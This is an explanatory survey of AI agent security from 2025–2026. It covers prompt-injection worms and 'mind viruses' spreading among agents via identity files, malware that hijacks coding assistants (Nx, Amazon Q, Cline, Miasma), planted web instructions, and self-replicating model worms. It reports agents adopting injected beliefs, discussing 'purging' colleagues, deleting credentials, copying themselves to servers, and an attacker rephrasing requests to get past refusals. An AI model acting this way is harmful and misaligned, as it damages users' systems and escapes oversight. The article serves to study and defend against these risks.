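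Hardly anyone seems to use it. In April 2026 the team collected every OpenClaw configuration file it could find on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. None of the 82 readable files turned on the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login to reach the agent, but that doesn't help against a message that arrives through a chat the agent already belongs to. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and many of the files were templates. But the sample included 14 active deployments and 36 backups of settings that people had used, and none of these had either control.

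Ready-made personality templates do little to fill the gap. Of 393 SOUL.md templates, 55% contained no security advice. Zhang and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the templates that protected the agent's own files, with fewer than five in one place and none in another.

Some owners have tried the controls and given up. One reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and switched to a weaker setting. Zhang and colleagues therefore want the sandbox on by default, so that owners would have to choose to remove it.

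### Crossing from one framework to another

A worm can spread between agents that run on different frameworks. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested this on three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on repairs. In May 2026 they reported that the attack made three hops between agents that shared a messaging channel but ran on different frameworks. It needed no human action after the first message and no changes for each framework.

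The worm used the task lists that personal agents check for work at set intervals. Once an agent has saved the attacker's text in its list, the harness passes that text to the model at the next check. The interval limits how fast the worm spreads. If agents check every few minutes, it could reach everything on a shared channel in well under an hour.

Zha and Wang also passed an attack from an agent with few permissions to one that could run commands. The second agent used its own authority for the attacker, as Tymshare's compiler did for the customer. Zha and Wang's worm could survive summarising better than Zhang and colleagues' text copies, because they used language models to search for wording that still worked after another model shortened it.

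The evidence is weaker than for AgentWorm. Most results are marked as successful without the number of trials. The 100% success rates for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mean little without that number, and both models are small and older.

Their proposed defence, RTW-A, starts from the order of events in an attack:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

Untrusted text enters a file f (W), the harness later loads that file into the model's input (R), and the model then takes a high-risk action (A), such as sending a message or changing a setting. Each step may be legitimate by itself, which is why ordinary permissions don't catch the sequence. RTW-A breaks it in a different place for each kind of file:

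- The agent can't change its core start-up files at all. Only a signed update from an administrator can.
- The harness labels ordinary files that contain outside material, or anything the model wrote after reading such material. It won't load a labelled file while the model is able to take high-risk actions.
- The model can propose a new memory, but fixed rules decide whether to accept it, and they reject free-form instructions.
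- After the model reads an outside email or web page, the harness blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval until something other than the model clears the restriction.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. The proof is short because the rules directly forbid the dangerous steps. The hard part is meeting its four assumptions: the harness intercepts every relevant load and action, labels stay with a file even after a rename, the system starts clean, and the model can never clear a label. An agent with unrestricted shell access could easily break the first assumption.

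In tests on one of the three frameworks, RTW-A blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They say it left normal work undisturbed but give no measurements. It would clearly add work at the letting agency, where somebody would have to approve the assistant's every reply to an outside email, because the assistant sends each one after reading untrusted text.

### Mind viruses: persuasion without a malicious file

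AgentWorm spread best when it relied on a file for copying. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how far an idea can travel if one agent has to persuade the next. The researchers were from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Swiss university EPFL. They ran all the main experiments in a laboratory, using harnesses they had built.

The researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, write the persuasive texts. They tested how well each one spread, kept the best, showed Kimi the scores, and asked it for improved versions. For the chain experiments described below, they usually kept three of nine texts in each round, for up to 14 rounds, and also showed Kimi what the agents had said to each other. Claude models refused to do this job, although the researchers later used a few preliminary messages to get one of them to help with a text that Kimi couldn't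 make effective.

The first setting was a team of six agents working on a programming project. One agent carried a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans, and could only send messages to the other agents. At the end, another model read each agent's memory file and judged whether the agent had adopted the belief.

The whale text persuaded a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents to drop their work and design a whale translation project. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents wrote scripts to make the belief persist and discussed "purging" colleagues who hadn't adopted it, though seriously harmful actions were rare. The beliefs also spread poorly when the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to convince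 the others.

### The identity file and the chain

The chain experiment imitated OpenClaw more closely. Two agents had ten turns each to exchange messages. The harness then erased their conversation but kept their files, and each infected agent met a new agent.

Here the texts contained instructions to create a file that advertised a cryptocurrency, secretly mark a programmer's files, delete files from the user's home directory, or run an installation script from an unknown source. For each action, the researchers found a version of the text that spread steadily from agent to agent. The Russian security magazine Xakep reports that in one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 deleted a directory of credentials and keys because the text had convinced it that a previous user had left a mess on a shared machine.

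The infection rate depended heavily on where an agent saved the text. In 88% of cases the agent saved it in SOUL.md, and those agents infected the next one 55% of the time. Agents that saved it in an ordinary file did so 17% of the time, mainly because they overlooked or ignored the text after restarting. This happened in 68% of their meetings, compared with 23% for agents with the text in SOUL.md. The average success rate across both groups was about 50%, so the reproduction number would exceed 1 once an infected agent met more than two others.

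The agents chose where to save the text, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, and an agent that avoided SOUL.md may also have been less convinced. Zha and Wang found that text loaded as part of a user's request was more effective than text in the system prompt, where SOUL.md is loaded. The two findings are compatible, because the task lists in their study also reached the model automatically, whereas an ordinary file has no effect until the agent decides to open it.

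Beliefs degraded as agents passed them along, much as AgentWorm's chat messages did. After several hops, a text about American dominance had become one about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. The search for better texts produced the same remedy AgentWorm used, an instruction to copy the text exactly. In runs of 20 hops, where only SOUL.md was kept between meetings, all four action texts reached the end, and some altered versions were better at infecting new agents than the originals.

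A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the text from its SOUL.md and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers had developed most of these texts against Haiku, so the other models' results show how well the attacks transfer, not how those models would do against attacks designed for them. Sonnet is an exception, because the researchers tried to develop texts against it and failed.

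### How strong is one paragraph of warning?

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to the default SOUL.md describing mind viruses and instructing the agent to refuse any request that asked it both to do something and to pass the request on. The action texts almost completely stopped spreading. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to clean their own files.

To test whether an attacker could adapt to the warning, the team reran its search for 15 rounds against agents that had been given it. None of the more than 150 new texts spread beyond one hop. The most successful, a toned-down version of the cryptocurrency advert, infected the first agent about 5% of the time.

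This test did use adapted attacks, but it was narrow, covering only Claude Haiku 4.5, the four actions and mostly one method of writing texts. The researchers didn't try known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its rules, and they say one might defeat the warning. They still expect defenders to keep the advantage, because a text without a clear instruction to spread soon dies out, and the warning describes exactly that instruction.

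The strictest warning in the AgentWorm study was far less effective, possibly because it told agents to protect their files but didn't mention requests that spread themselves. Other possible reasons are that the studies used different models, that people designed AgentWorm's attack, and that AgentWorm could arrive in a skill, whose set-up steps an agent may follow without treating them as a message from a stranger. Testing the mind-virus paragraph against AgentWorm would be the obvious way to find out which of these matters most, but neither study did so.

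### Why the two studies disagree about the danger

Zhang and colleagues project that an infection would persist in most of a network of 40,000 agents, while Papadopoulos and colleagues call mind viruses a real but currently limited threat. They disagree partly because they measured different things. AgentWorm could use links and skills to deliver exact copies, and it ran on models that mostly complied. The attack in *Mind Viruses* had to persuade the model at every hop, and sometimes the model recognised the attack.

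Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out alternatives to the worm. An attacker who controls one agent in a small team can often reach the shared computer directly, and anyone who wants to influence agents on a social network can flood it with posts. A worm is worth the trouble only when the target is several steps away, such as an agent with access to payments deep inside a company. More companies may start using such agents.

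The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts up to 18 March 2026 and found that about 400 accounts had made about 2,000 attempts to start something like a mind virus. They found no clear case of agents passing one on to further agents. The most prominent attempt depended on seven accounts that posted at matching intervals, and nearly all the other accounts involved stopped when those seven did.

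Their own attempts on a private copy of Moltbook also failed, because agents treated what they read there as untrustworthy and other posts diluted the message. They got a text to spread only by adding an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md directly. With Gemini 3 Flash, about 60% of attempts then spread across one hop. This fits the AgentWorm results, in which skills were the most dangerous route. An agent that gets others to install something is a stronger threat than one that only persuades them to join.

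The sandbox and the warning paragraph both worked well in tests, so the danger in practice depends largely on whether owners use them. The sandbox was off in all the public files that Zhang and colleagues examined.

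## Coding assistants: attacks on developers seen outside the laboratory

A coding assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI or OpenAI's Codex is an agent that reads a project's files, writes code and runs commands with the developer's permissions. The developer's computer usually also holds tokens, which are digital keys to code stores, cloud accounts and the services that distribute finished software. Thieves wanted these keys long before coding assistants existed, and since 2025 they have also used the assistants to go after them. Most of the evidence comes from confirmed attacks.

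### How the attacker got into Nx

Nx is a free tool for building large JavaScript projects. Developers install it from npm, a public registry of software packages. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) puts Nx's downloads at 4.6 million a week. On 26 August 2025, somebody published malicious versions of Nx on npm.

The Nx team keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change by opening a "pull request". An automatic check pasted the title of each pull request into a command without cleaning it, so a command hidden in the title would run, much like one hidden in the Wi-Fi password on Unitree's robots. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, that the check had the project's permissions instead of those of the person who opened the pull request, and that an old default setting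 let it change the project's files. The attacker used the check to start the team's publishing process with a substituted script, which sent out the token that npm accepts as proof of the right to publish Nx.

Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the change that introduced the flaw to the afternoon of 21 August. Security researcher Adnan Khan pointed out the flaw on Twitter that evening. The Nx team tried to undo the change the next day, but the faulty version remained accessible, and the attacker used it on 24 August.

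The malicious packages stayed on npm for four hours. The team knew they had not come from its normal process because they lacked the signature that ties a package to the system that built it. But npm lets users install unsigned packages.

### An order typed by malware

An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as somebody installs it. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) describes such a script in the Nx package, which collected passwords and tokens on Linux and Mac computers. The script also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with approval requests switched off and told it to search the disk for files that might hold something valuable. The script then uploaded the stolen data to a new public repository, or project folder, in the victim's GitHub account.

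The malware was already running under the developer's account and sent its order through the same command line the developer uses, so the attack was not prompt injection. The assistant had little evidence that the order came from anyone but the developer.

StepSecurity, a company that analysed the attack, called it the first known case of its kind, according to *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack*. Gooding and her colleagues at the security company Socket called it one of the first. The method has a fairly clear appeal to attackers, because security software can learn to recognise a program that hunts for wallets and keys but has fewer signs to detect in a paragraph of English.

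### From leaked tokens to private code

The cloud-security company Wiz collected data on more than a thousand of the victims. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that over 1,700 users had secrets exposed publicly and that more than 2,000 of the leaked secrets were real and distinct.

GitHub took the repositories down, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid more than 24 hours later. GitHub revoked most of them between the evenings of 29 and 30 August, after which about 5% still worked.

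That was too late for many victims. On 28 and 29 August, somebody used the tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public through at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. Wiz found thousands more valid credentials in those repositories. From 31 August, two hijacked accounts published another 500 or more repositories from a single organisation. Each theft therefore supplied credentials for another. The attack was not a worm, however, because someone had to run a script against the stolen tokens.

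Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority did not know the attack had affected them. The public repositories had often appeared in employees' personal accounts, which employers' logs don't cover.

### Where the assistants refused or failed

The assistants contributed much less to the theft than the headlines suggested. About half the victims had at least one of the three installed, usually Claude Code. Some of the installed assistants didn't work because the user had run out of credit or hadn't finished setting them up.

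Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini refused less often. The attacker rewrote the request at least twice during the attack. One version described the search as an authorised security test, a phrase Wiz links directly to refusals. Gemini's default settings, which confine it to the current project, blocked almost another quarter of its searches. In many other cases the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

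The AI search produced stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets among about 20,000 files. The script's ordinary code, which looked directly in the places where tokens are usually kept, caused most of the damage.

Safety training does not explain most of this. Claude accepted about three in four requests, and many of the failures came from careless instructions that a more patient attacker could correct. The restriction to the project folder is more reassuring because it didn't depend on whether the model accepted the request.

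Attackers compromised Nx again on 18 May 2026, this time through its extension for the code editor VS Code. The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the malicious version was available for 11 minutes and that, by the Nx team's count, it compromised a "few users". The malware stole secrets from Claude Code's settings. It also contained code to give further malicious packages valid signatures; the first attack had been detected because its packages lacked them.

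### Amazon Q: an order to delete everything

An attack on users of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, narrowly failed in July 2025. An intruder obtained a token for the public source code of the assistant's VS Code extension and added an instruction for the assistant. Amazon's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. The instruction was to delete the user's files, as well as storage, servers and user accounts in Amazon's cloud, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

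Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), confirmed that it had shipped the malicious code, but found that a syntax error had kept it from running and that no customer's systems had changed. This is Amazon's own finding, though mass deletion would have been hard to hide. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the extension had been installed more than 964,000 times, but that total covers all installations since launch and doesn't show how many people received the bad version.

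A person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that Amazon had handed over administrator credentials "on a silver platter". TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* reports that the code was meant as a warning about Amazon's security. The incident doesn't show how the model would have responded, because the instruction apparently never reached it.

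### Cline: an instruction in a title

The developers of Cline, another coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports, or "issues", that people post on GitHub. Adnan Khan, who had warned about Nx, found that the agent had far more authority than sorting requires. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains that anyone with a GitHub account could inject instructions into the agent from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026. An attacker could then tamper with files that the sorting process shared with the release process, and so obtain the tokens for publishing Cline. Khan published his findings on 9 February after his private reports went unanswered.

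Eight days later, someone used a stolen token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. According to Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one machine can download a package several times. Cline saw no malicious behaviour, according to The Hacker News (2026), but the release had given developers an agent they had not chosen, with broad permissions.

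The company has confirmed the token theft and the unauthorised release, but it was outside investigators who linked them to prompt injection. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an instruction in the title of one GitHub issue. If that is right, prompt injection led to the release of altered software in a confirmed attack, which Morris II and AgentWorm had only suggested was possible.

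Nx could fix its title check, but an agent that sorts issues has to act on what their titles mean. Cline stopped using an agent to sort issues.

### Miasma: opening the folder is enough

The largest of these attacks came in June 2026 from Miasma, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to spread. On 3 June it put 57 malicious packages on npm and, in a parallel run, wrote directly to projects on GitHub. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes a change, labelled as a routine update, that configured five developer tools, including Claude Code, to start the malware.

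Coding tools let a project include settings that run a command when somebody opens it, for example to prepare a test database. The Miasma worm added its own settings to projects, so a developer who opened an infected project could start the malware without installing anything. Several of the tools gave no warning. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026), which calls the latest version of the worm Hades, reports that with one stolen GitHub token it could write the same settings into every project the victim was allowed to change.

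The harness ran the command, so the worm didn't need a model to follow malicious instructions. The worm's reproduction number, R, depends on how widely developers share projects. If a victim can change ten projects, and one other developer with a usable token opens the infected copy of each, R is 10.

Dataminr (2026) blames Miasma for the disabling of 73 Microsoft repositories and the compromise of 32 packages from the software company Red Hat, besides the 57 on npm. On 9 June somebody published what they claimed was the complete toolkit, with components aimed at 15 coding agents. These figures make Miasma stronger evidence than Nx of how far such an attack can spread, but they don't show how many people lost credentials or what the thieves did with them.

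### The file in the downloads folder

Forever Security, which sells protection for developers' computers, reported a much smaller case on 22 October 2026. It had found an AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder of one customer's machine. Coding assistants read files of that name for a project's instructions, much as OpenClaw does when it starts. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, connect to a tool chosen by the attacker and install a malicious npm package.

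Forever's product blocked the package, and the company reported no meaningful damage. Its researchers don't know how the AGENTS.md file got into the downloads folder, but they note that a website can put a file there without the user clicking anything. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and the downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

In the researchers' laboratory, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute. The researchers also tested a similar file on Claude Code, which followed it about half the time and sent its traffic, including the login token, to their server. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* attributes the theft of tokens to the file on the customer's machine, but the theft took place in the laboratory test.

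Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an assistant is supposed to follow its instruction file. That seems too generous to the companies, since either could stop its assistant from loading instructions from the downloads folder, where few people keep a project on purpose.

### Why the developer sees nothing unusual

An attack through a coding assistant can look like ordinary work in a company's log. The assistant might open a settings file, install a package and create a repository on GitHub, all of which a developer may do in a normal morning. The company has approved the assistant, the credentials are genuine, and the company can hardly block GitHub. To detect the attack, someone would have to know that the developer never asked for these actions, which the log usually can't show.

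The Nx malware was unusually easy to notice in one respect, because it shut down an infected computer whenever the user opened a new terminal window. Later attacks have been harder to notice. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension appeared under Anthropic's verified account in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so a user could get the tampered copy without doing anything. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the copy was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users.

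The extension sent the attacker details of the machine, including the names of stored credentials but not the credentials themselves, and tried to set up remote access. Cursor says the remote access setup failed on most computers for lack of administrator rights. Updating the extension does not remove what the malware left behind. By 2 November neither company had explained how the copy appeared under Anthropic's account, though an Anthropic employee said the company's own systems were not compromised.

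A stolen login can be even harder to notice. One add-on for Codex worked as advertised for about a month before an update began stealing users' login tokens, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads*. The malicious code never appeared in the add-on's public source on GitHub, so developers who read the source would not have found it. The researcher who discovered the theft says that one of the tokens never expires. Whoever holds it can keep using the account, and the requests that reach OpenAI's servers look like the owner's.

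Scanners also have trouble detecting these attacks. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file, disguised as part of a coding exercise, that security engines missed for several days. In a laboratory demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team, the project contained no obvious malicious code for a scanner to find. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) explains that Claude Code followed routine set-up steps that led it to fetch and run a harmful program from elsewhere.

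### Planted instructions on the public web

Assistants also read web pages, and two studies published in April 2026 looked for instructions planted there. Google's researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2 to 3 billion pages a month. They first searched for phrases typical of such instructions, then had a Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place, and then checked the results by hand. They needed all three stages because most matches came from articles about prompt injection. At this scale, a filter that wrongly flags one page in a million would raise 2,000 to 3,000 false alarms a month.

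Much of what remained was harmless or self-interested. Some site owners wanted assistants to change their tone, recommend a business or stay away. A few pages were designed to steal data, and others contained commands to delete the reader's files. Google judged that most of them were experiments or pranks by individuals and were unlikely to work.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3), but three months is a short time for judging a trend. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

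The security company Forcepoint examined individual web pages that contained instructions for AI agents. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) describes one page with instructions for any agent with access to payments to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another contained a request for a secret key, and a third contained a demand for a poem about corn. Sewani concludes that criminals are actively using the technique, but the pages show only that someone published the instructions, not that an agent obeyed them or that anyone lost money.

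Sewani also found the same wording on several sites and took it as a sign of organised tools, but people may just as well have copied it from the many published examples that turned up in Google's search. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google's archive leaves out most social media, and neither study covered private email or the files on a developer's own computer.

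## Worms that use language models to attack new machines

The Nx malware used coding assistants only to search for valuable files. A person had planned the rest of the attack in advance. In 2026 researchers built worms in which a language model does the planning. The model examines each new machine, picks a way in and tries something else if that fails. The captured machines can supply the computing power to run more copies of the model.

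A worm with its own language model can attack machines that run no AI model, such as office servers and cameras, because it gets in through software flaws and weak passwords. A worm made only of text can spread only to AI agents that read and follow its instructions.

### A plan for each machine

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of methods of breaking into computers; the Morris worm had four. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, used a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, and it could not use that flaw on patched computers.

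In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which tested whether a worm could work out a separate attack for each machine it met. The worm planned its attacks with an open-weight model from 2025. The researchers did not retrain the model and, according to Scientific American, have not disclosed which one it was. It fits on a single GPU, a processor suited to the arithmetic that models need, but the GPU must be a powerful one with 80 gigabytes of memory.

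On a captured machine with such a GPU, the worm is designed to install both its harness and the model. On a camera or a small server, it installs only the harness, which sends its prompts to the model on a captured GPU machine. The copies share the passwords they find and reserve their targets so that two of them don't attack the same machine.

The harness takes the model through an attack in stages, from finding a machine to gaining administrator rights on it and installing a new copy there. At each stage it gives the model only the relevant information, including a record of what has already failed, and it can also look up published flaws. Guan and colleagues argue that small models did badly in earlier hacking tests mainly because they lacked technical knowledge, which a good harness can supply. If they are right, testing a model without a harness will understate what an attacker could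 do with it.

### Seven days among 33 vulnerable machines

The researchers ran this experiment in a laboratory, on a closed network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. The virtual machines imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices, and the researchers planted at least one weakness in each. Some weaknesses were well-known software flaws, and others were mistakes such as a default password. In each of 15 runs, the team started one agent on one machine and left it alone for seven days.

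| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of all 33 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% | |
| Worm gained administrator rights | 23.1 | 70% | 73.8% |
| Worm started a new copy | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but they calculated that figure from only the 31.3 machines on which it had found the weakness. The worm exploited 70% of all 33 machines. Their replication figure, 61.8%, is a percentage of all 33.

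Single attempts to take control of a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In about two-thirds of the failures, the model chose a suitable method but carried it out incorrectly, often because of a simple error in its code. After a failure, the worm could try again, sometimes from another captured machine. With an independent 44% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts per machine would have captured about 95% of the machines (1 − 0.56⁵). The worm had captured 70% after a week, so some machines were probably much harder to capture than others. The model did worst with websites, Windows systems and attacks that depended on finding a password somewhere else.

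Three further machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The harness supplied published information about these flaws, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An attacker could therefore keep such a worm up to date by adding documents to its library, without changing the model. This would put organisations that take weeks to install patches at risk.

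The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Its growth was roughly linear at first, but a network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would become exponential in a network of thousands.

Several times, the model rewrote the worm's code after an attack or an attempt to copy the worm failed. The researchers therefore checked the machines directly instead of relying on the worm's logs. They also confined the worm to the laboratory with barriers placed outside the virtual machines, where it could not alter them.

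### Why switching off an AI service would not stop it

According to Guan and colleagues, Claude Code carried out 80% to 90% of the operations in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so the company can close an attacker's account, and the attacker then has to find another model to plan the attack.

Nobody can do this to the Toronto worm. Anyone can download its model, and the worm is designed to run it on captured machines. Every existing copy would still work if the model's developer went out of business. The developer's safety training is also a weak obstacle, because an attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can undo the safety training. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that "basically any strategy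 you Google for removing safeguards from a model works".

The worm also doesn't have to cross an outside company's network, unlike the Jeep attack, which had to cross Sprint's. The owner of the infected network can still disconnect captured machines, but has to find them first.

Guan and colleagues claim that disabling any subset of the captured machines would not neutralise the worm, because the rest would keep operating and could reinfect the cleaned ones. This seems too strong. A copy on a camera cannot plan anything by itself. If defenders removed every captured machine that was running the model, the remaining copies would have no model to query. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network counted as GPU machines, so defenders there could have started with those five, though they would also have had to deal with any captured GPU machines outside the network.

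The Toronto team kept the worm from using stolen accounts with commercial AI services. Anthropic has described a worm that would depend on such accounts, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. If an AI company noticed the stolen credentials, it could cancel them to stop the worm from using its models.

### What the experiment left out

The test network had no antivirus software and no active firewall, and nobody was watching for intruders. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine. In a real company, the worm would have to search among well-protected machines for a few vulnerable ones, and each failed attempt would be another chance to notice it. The experiment measures how well the worm attacks weak machines but doesn't estimate how long it would last in a defended network.

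The researchers also gave the worm no way to hide its traffic or cover its tracks, and it did not conceal how much computing power it was using. A criminal would presumably try to add these features.

The claim that the worm can run on stolen computing power rests on a separate test. In the 15 main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of the laboratory's own GPUs, even after the worm had captured a machine that counted as having a GPU, because the team had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once. The team then tested whether the worm could install the model on a captured machine with a real GPU, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Spreading and installing the model are therefore each feasible, but the main runs don't show how well the worm would do both together for a week. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm look faster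 than it would be if it began with a single GPU machine.

The study had not yet passed peer review, according to Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it*. In Scientific American, University of Toronto professor David Lie called the study a "wake-up call". He was not directly involved in it but had commented on the manuscript.

### Copying a model to the next server

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI-safety group in Berkeley, published a simpler test. An agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, find the credentials it needed, and install a model there with a copy of its harness and instructions. The new copy could then attack another server the same way.

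Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger model from the previous version of the series, succeeded in 6% to 19%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, up from about 5% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so in this test they installed a Qwen model on the captured server. Claude's 81% success rate therefore covers only one step. If the installed model had to attack the next server without help, Qwen's lower success rate would apply from then on. For the reproduction number to exceed 1, each copy would have to attack at least four suitable servers at a 33% success rate, or at least 17 at 6%.

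Palisade had instructed the models to copy themselves, so the test measured their ability to do it but doesn't show whether they would try on their own. The servers were also deliberately vulnerable. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* repeats comments from The Guardian in which Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also pointed to the size of the models, since an attacker who sends 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in is easy to notice. A harness that only sends questions to a model elsewhere avoids most of that traffic, which is one reason the Toronto design doesn't put a model on every machine.

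### Anthropic's television boxes

Both experiments needed powerful GPUs. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported on whether a worm could work using only the cheap connected devices found in people's homes. To give a sense of scale, it cited Kimwolf, a botnet that had infected more than two million devices at its peak. Most were off-brand Android television boxes, according to an AFP article in The Herald.

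These devices have poor security, partly because nobody maintains them. Security writer Bruce Schneier explains in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that many connected devices can't be repaired after somebody finds a flaw, so owners have to throw them away and buy new ones.

Anthropic first tested whether such hardware could run a useful model. It bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each, connected them and split the model Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Together they processed 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that rate, a few sentences (100 tokens) take more than four minutes.

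A worm that reaches an unfamiliar device has to get a model running on it without help. In a second test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did this on eight of nine types of hardware, from Mac computers to large servers. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of its television boxes, one installation would take Qwen 28 to 51 hours and Gemma 71 to 150 hours.

The third test came closest to a worm. Anthropic set up eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and started an agent on one of them. The agent had to find the next device, copy files to it, get a model running there and continue. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

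Anthropic made the break-in easy by leaving a maintenance connection open without a password on each device, so the agent didn't have to find a flaw or guess a password. GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, credits "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" with success. The stronger models may include closed ones, whose weights a worm could not carry with it.

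So only models too large for the devices could plan the spread. Anthropic expects this gap to close soon, and projected from past improvements in general ability that models of about 30 billion parameters would be good enough by the end of 2026. Canal would have guessed the summer of 2027. Even if the projection is correct, speed would remain a problem, because a more capable model of the same size doesn't run any faster on a television box.

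Two million hijacked boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma. At 0.39 tokens per second each, the copies would together produce about 52,000 tokens per second, which Anthropic equates to roughly 40 H100s, a type of GPU common in data centres. A single company can easily rent that many, so the boxes would be attractive mainly because they cost the attacker nothing and have no single owner who could turn them off.

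Tom's Hardware calculates that installing a model on two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's time, at 28 hours each. But the agents would work in parallel, so the worm might spread faster than that figure suggests. If each copy produced another every 28 hours, one copy would become two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. This assumes that every attempt succeeds, a new victim is always within reach and one device can run a copy. If each copy needed 15 devices, it would take far longer. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV*, Anthropic expects something like "slime mould" at first and says that no full rogue replicator exists yet.

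### Is it really a worm?

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech, has studied Internet worms since the early 2000s. He co-wrote a study of Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that in 2016 helped knock Amazon, Twitter and other sites offline for many users. He expects self-replicating models to appear, but in Engadget he disputes what Anthropic has demonstrated.

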